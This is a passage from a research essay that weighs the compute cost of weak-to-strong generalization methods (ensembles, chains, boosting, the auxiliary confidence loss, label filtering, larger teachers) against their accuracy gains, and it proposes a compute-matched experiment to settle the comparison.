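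The weak models had 3 billion parameters. The table gives GPU hours on a machine with four NVIDIA L40s. WSPO is an earlier method that trains the student to reproduce the change between the weak model's two versions.

| Method | Llama3-8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, weak model before preference training | 11.42 | 10.68 |
| Naive, weak model after preference training | 11.78 | 11.18 |
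| ConG-S | 11.48 | 10.78 |
| ConG | 14.78 | 13.80 |
| WSPO | 18.38 | 16.97 |

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* concludes that both versions of ConG need essentially the same compute to train as existing methods. This is true of ConG-S, but full ConG took 23% to 25% longer than naive training on answers from the same preference-trained teacher.

The difference may be larger, because the hours reported for ConG may not include the ConG-S stage that comes first. ConG-S trains for two epochs, which takes 12 operations per parameter for each token of answer length. One epoch of DPO takes about 16, because the student trains on two answers per question and a frozen copy of it also processes both. If the DPO stage lasted one epoch, we would expect it to take about a third longer than ConG-S, or 14.4 hours for the Qwen student. This is close to the 13.80 hours reported, which suggests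 the reported time covers only the DPO stage. If so, both stages together would take 24.6 hours, 2.2 times as long as naive training.

The table also leaves out the work done before the student's training begins. The researchers prepared the preference-trained weak model by generating five answers to each question with the weak model, scoring them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and training the weak model by DPO on the best and worst. For answers of equal length and one epoch of training, the formula gives 30 + 80 + 48 = 158 for these steps with the Qwen models. Two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning for the 7-billion-parameter student come to only 84, so the preparation could require more compute than the first stage it supports. The naive method needs the same preparation when it uses this weak model, but neither method needs it if a suitable model already exists.

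ConG itself adds only about 20 in the same units, for running two weak models instead of one and having the student write its own answers. But the operation count understates the delay, because two-model decoding does not yet work fully with common techniques for speeding up generation. Keeping both versions of the weak model also makes the system more complicated to run.

### After training

The finished student has the same number of parameters whichever method produced it, so running it takes no more compute. Agrawal and colleagues note this for EnsemW2S, and it is also true of chains and repeated rounds. A student with 14 billion parameters needs about 28 billion operations per token. The extra compute for three rounds in the first example is therefore enough to generate eight times as many tokens as the training set contained. For a training set of 10 million tokens, that is 80 million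 tokens, which a popular system could generate very quickly.

Stacking is an exception because it produces a mixture of several students that all have to run, unless the developer trains one model to imitate the mixture. Using a weak ensemble directly also takes more compute. Five 3-billion-parameter teachers together take about 30 billion operations per token, compared with 14 billion for the 7-billion-parameter student they would otherwise train.

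## Whether the gains repay the cost

Most ways of adding teachers or rounds improve the student by no more than four percentage points, and most at least double the computation. In the table, relative cost means total computation compared with one teacher and one round. These figures are estimates that apply the operation count to each experiment's model sizes, assuming the same number of tokens at every stage. Gains are in points of accuracy unless the table gives another measure.

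| Experiment | Gain | Relative cost | Correct labels needed | Compute-matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues: 7 or 17 copies of one model | 0 to 1.9 | 2.4 to 6.1 | To train the teachers | No |
| Lang and colleagues: four teachers, different debates | 0.4 to 0.9 over one teacher with a debate | Over 2.2 | To train the teachers | No |
| Cui and colleagues: five different models, Bayesian loss | 2.3 over the best single teacher (SciQ) | 1.7 | To train the teachers | No |
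| Agrawal and colleagues: up to five boosted models | 1.0 to 3.9 | Up to 2.2 | To train teachers and student, and to choose the number of teachers | No |
| Liu and Alahi: eight specialists | Over 15% in PGR | About 1, since only linear layers train | To train the teachers | No |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: labels on which two teachers agree | −1.3 to 2.0 | Under 1.1 for the largest students | None | No, but equal numbers of examples |
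| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: unfiltered chess chain | 1.0 for the largest student | 2.2 | To train the first teacher | No, but equal numbers of examples |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: filtered chess chain | 4.1 over one filtered step | At least 2.2 | To train the first teacher and a filter at each link | No, but equal numbers of examples |
| Ye and colleagues: three label refinements | 2.0 from the first to the third | 3.9 | To train the teacher and the judge | No |
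| Lyu and colleagues: three rounds of mutual teaching | 18.5 on a reward model's scale | Over 10 | Good answers and examples of bad behaviour | No |

None of these comparisons is compute-matched, so they don't show that extra teachers or rounds are the best use of the extra computation. Using equal numbers of training examples rules out that the final student simply saw more data, but the chain still uses more than half its computation before that student starts training.

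With a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, the budget of the chess chain would cover 23 small teachers instead of one, or one small teacher and 2.2 times as many training questions. It would also cover a single teacher of about 14 billion parameters, as large as the student.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which introduced RAVEN, at least compares RAVEN with several of the other methods in one setup. These are a chain, the Bayesian loss, co-supervised learning and a single-teacher method called the auxiliary confidence loss. For text, the chain goes from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to a 3-billion one and then a 7-billion one, which would take about 1.5 times the computation of going directly from the first to the last. Each step uses the same fine-tuning recipe as the other methods, but direct training gets no extra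 computation to match.

### A change to the loss that costs almost nothing

The auxiliary confidence loss is the cheapest of the rivals. Burns and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to let a student keep its own answer when it disagrees with its teacher. For yes-or-no questions, the loss is

Loss = (1 − α)·CE(p, w) + α·CE(p, s)

CE is cross-entropy, p is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", w is the teacher's, and s is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

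This is the same as training on a single mixed label, (1 − α)·w + α·s. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%, which would reverse its answer. With α at 0.5, the target is 65%, so the student becomes less sure but still answers "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is 82.5%, so the student becomes slightly surer. The loss preserves wrong answers as well as right ones, so it helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

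The student computes p anyway, so the method needs no extra model or pass. It does need a cut-off for the rounding, which Burns and colleagues chose so that exactly half of each batch rounded to "yes", because half the correct answers in their balanced datasets were "yes". Choosing the cut-off this way made little difference for most datasets but mattered a lot for a few, and it is practical only with a small number of possible answers.

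With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No ensemble or chain in the table comes close to that, though PGR is hard to compare across tasks. The loss also led students to copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But for smaller students it did slightly worse than naive training, and where teacher and student were close in size it helped little or hurt performance.

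Later results have been much less impressive. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tried the loss on GPT-2 models with a harmlessness dataset and found a slight improvement. It set α to only 0.2 because small batches made the student's contribution unstable. Swapping the student's prediction and the weak label in the cross-entropy helped consistently, and also adds almost no computation. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), students tended to get worse as the maximum α rose from 0 to 1.

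The results on open-ended chat in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* are the most discouraging. Each score below is the average of four win rates from two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard. The weak models had three billion parameters.

| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Weak labels | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Weak labels with confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
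| Labels from the weak model after preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| ConG-S | 48.0 | 36.7 |

The confidence loss added 1.9 points in both families, nearly all of it on AlpacaEval2, but both students still scored about ten points lower than before training. Improving the weak model before it wrote the labels helped far more. ConG-S, which uses versions of the weak model from before and after preference training, helped even more and took almost the same student training time.

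I don't think these results refute the 2023 finding. The large gain came from the widest gap between teacher and student, whereas the student in the chat experiment had less than three times as many parameters as its teacher. Burns and colleagues had already found little benefit at narrow gaps. Open-ended text also lacks the short list of possible answers that the original version relies on. Still, the later evidence is a reason not to assume a gain of 55 points of PGR on a new task.

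In Cui and colleagues' SciQ experiment, the loss and the extra teachers worked better together. Adding the loss to the best single teacher gained 1.1 points, five teachers without the loss gained nothing, and five teachers with the loss and Bayesian training gained 3.4. A developer with that setup should try the loss before adding four more teachers, but would then have some reason to add them.

Burns and colleagues found two other alternatives that take little compute. On seven language tasks, they put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt of the largest models and did no fine-tuning. This matched or beat naive fine-tuning, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss did better. For reward modelling, where chains did not help, their best method first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without preference labels. If that stage uses as many tokens as the later fine-tuning,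 the whole procedure takes at most about twice as much compute as the basic one.

### More labels from the same teacher

A 0.6-billion-parameter teacher can write 13 answers with the computation that an 8-billion-parameter teacher needs for one. Bansal and colleagues compared training on data from smaller and larger models in *Smaller, Weaker, yet Better* (2024). According to Agrawal and colleagues, larger datasets from the weaker model gave better weak-to-strong results in that work.

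The saving is smaller when a large student has to train on every label. With the 14-billion-parameter student, labelling takes only 1.2 of the basic method's 88.8 units, so doubling the training set nearly doubles the total. Extra labels add little to the total only if the developer discards most of them and trains on the best.

The benefit of training on only some of the teacher's labels depends on how the developer chooses them. In 2023, Burns and colleagues kept the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. In the multiple-choice experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the teachers scored 43% and 53%, and choosing labels by confidence alone changed the students' accuracy by −0.3 to 0.4 points. When the teacher's prompt included five worked examples, the same rule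 raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and all eight students did better than with the two-teacher filter.

The trust filter gained 1.0 to 6.2 points over naive training in a single step. It takes much less computation than a chain, even when it discards many labels. Its main drawback is that it needs a large set of questions with known answers. For anyone who has such a set, a filter on one teacher is worth trying before adding teachers or links.

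### One larger teacher

Two experiments come close to comparing several small teachers with one larger teacher, and both favour the larger one. In Sang and colleagues' work, 17 copies of GPT-2 small produced labels with 68.9% accuracy, against 69.4% for a single GPT-2 medium. The GPT-2 XL student reached 68.2% accuracy with the 17 copies and 73.0% with the single larger teacher. Using the 17 copies also more than doubled the operation count for the whole procedure. The test set's standard error of about one point is too small to explain the 4.8-point difference between the students, though that difference could vary between training runs.

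Agrawal and colleagues boosted 1.5-billion-parameter models as well as the 3-billion ones. Adding the reported gains to the single models' scores gives the following accuracies for the teachers themselves on the random splits:

| Test | One 1.5B model | Up to five boosted 1.5B models | One 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 46.0% | 46.4% | 54.0% |
| Quartz | 74.2% | 76.5% | 81.3% |
| Math-mc | 47.2% | 49.4% | 61.7% |

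Even the smallest possible ensemble, two 1.5-billion-parameter models, takes as much computation as one three-billion-parameter model. Boosting closed between 5% and 33% of the gap.

A larger teacher is less clearly worthwhile in the chess experiment. For the largest student, the filtered chain beat one filtered step from an 8-billion-parameter teacher by 2.1 points. By operation count, the direct step takes about 1.7 times as much computation as the basic method, and the chain takes about 2.2 times as much. If the difference in score is real, the chain gains about two points over the direct step for about a third more computation.

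In mathematics, a better teacher barely improved the student's score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which scored 4.3%, 10.9% and 18.9% themselves. An 8-billion-parameter student given their filtered labels scored 26.6%, 27.9% and 27.4% respectively. The student learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, so most of the computation went into the student whichever teacher it had.

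Using a larger supervisor is an option only because the supervisors are models. If the weak supervisor stands for the best available human expert, a developer has no stronger one to turn to. The closest equivalent is to give each expert more time per label, which again means choosing between a few careful labels and many quick ones.

### Training on the correct labels alone

Developers can also skip the weak labels and train the strong model on whatever correct labels they have. In Agrawal and colleagues' main experiments, this takes 42 units of computation. Adding one weak teacher's labels raises that to 108, and using five boosted teachers raises it to 240.

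Across the nine tests, one teacher's labels improved on the correct labels alone by a median of 0.7 points, but on two tests they made no difference or did slightly worse. The ensemble's labels improved on the correct labels alone by a median of 2.7 points, and by at least 1.2 on every test. Boosting therefore looks better against this baseline than the usual comparison suggests, because a single weak teacher helped so little. However, boosting used nearly six times as much computation as direct training, and nobody used that much computation to tune or lengthen the direct run.

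### What blurs the comparisons

Agrawal and colleagues used correctly labelled validation data to decide how many boosted models to keep, a setting that the single-teacher baseline doesn't have. But the validation questions matched the experts' training questions, so on the easy-to-hard splits they were easy enough that people could plausibly label them. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking agreement with held-out weak labels, which requires no correct answers.

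A related problem is that the best of many methods can look better than the baseline by chance. If 20 variants are all as good as the baseline and each score has a standard error of one point, the best variant will look about 1.9 points better on average. That is as large as several of the gains in the table. An automated system searching thousands of variants makes the problem worse unless it confirms its best variants on new tasks. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of those checks.

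The number of runs also matters. Agrawal and colleagues ran their Pythia experiments three times. A student of 2.8 billion parameters improved from 61.5% to 64.0% on average when an ensemble replaced its one-billion-parameter teacher. The two averages have standard errors of 1.4 and 0.9 points, so the standard error of the 2.5-point gain is about 1.7 points. The gain in this one pair could easily be chance, although all 15 pairs improved on that split.

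Chains can use more unlabelled data than direct training. Burns and colleagues' chess chain used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at each of its three steps, three times as many as direct training used. The final student trained on the same number either way, but the chain's intermediate models had trained on puzzles that direct training did not use.

Researchers also judge success against different baselines. Li and Cai prove that none of three results implies another: beating the combined labels, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct labels. Sang and colleagues' XL student was more accurate than the single GPT-2 small teacher but less accurate than the 17-copy ensemble that taught it. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' tests on elementary mathematics, the student scored slightly above the strong ceiling. Readers told only that a student "beat its supervisor"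 can't tell which supervisor that was or whether the extra teachers helped.

Most of the tasks are small, such as answering multiple-choice questions or choosing single chess moves. The answers are easy to combine, and because they are short, labelling takes little compute. Using several teachers would take more compute if the answers were long. Most of the students also have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and a method's benefit can change greatly with the size gap between teacher and student, as it does for the confidence loss. The present figures could therefore be too high or too low for frontier models.

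### When a small gain is worth a large multiple

These multiples apply to a small amount of computation. Pretraining a 14-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Using one teacher and one round with ten million tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁷, roughly a millionth as much. Three rounds would still take less than four millionths of the pretraining computation, and a developer might accept that for a gain of even a tenth of a point.

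The gains can also matter more than they appear to. On the random split of Quartz, boosting removed about a fifth of the student's errors. If a company used a model to check a million actions for safety, one extra percentage point of accuracy would mean 10,000 fewer mistakes. When no person can supply correct answers, extra computation may be all the company can add.

I find this argument convincing for plain ensembles and for fine-tuning on modest datasets. It is weaker for methods whose gains depend on additional correct labels, such as boosting and filtered chains, because under the argument's assumptions nobody can get those labels. Labels for easier questions may be enough, as they were in the easy-to-hard experiments, but researchers would have to show this for each method on the task in question.

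The argument is also weaker for large reinforcement-learning runs. If such a run uses a tenth of the computation of pretraining, multiplying its computation by 3.5 adds a quarter of the pretraining computation. And if the extra errors removed are mostly random, a safety checker could improve by a point and still miss every instance of a failure that all its teachers missed.

### An experiment that would settle it

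A decisive experiment would fix the total computation, the number of correct labels and the pool of unlabelled questions, and count all tuning and validation against those limits. It would compare these uses of the same budget:

1. Direct training on the correct labels.
2. One small teacher, with the rest of the budget spent on more labels and tuning.
3. The same teacher with the confidence loss.
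4. The same teacher with a filter on its labels.
5. One larger teacher.
6. Several teachers from different model families.
7. Boosted teachers.
8. A chain.
9. Repeated label refinement.

Testing the methods at one, two and four times the basic method's budget would show whether their ranking changes as the budget grows. Methods that exceed the smallest budget would enter at the next one. The tasks should include multiple-choice questions, longer answers that a program can check, and human preferences, with test questions harder than any of the labelled ones. The comparison needs at least two gaps between teacher and student, one narrow and one very wide, because the confidence loss behaved differently in the two cases.

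If each method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two methods' mean scores over eight runs each has a standard error of 0.5 points. A one-point gain would then be two standard errors from zero. In the noisier Pythia example, the same precision would take about 33 runs of each method.

Testing nine methods at three budgets, with eight runs each, takes about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations per task with the 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student and ten million tokens. A modern accelerator sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 310 hours per task, and somewhat longer in practice because generating text is slow. A university laboratory could run these experiments. The results should list each final student's score alongside those of the untrained student, each individual teacher, the combined labels and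 the strong ceiling, so that readers can calculate the gain from whichever baseline applies to them.
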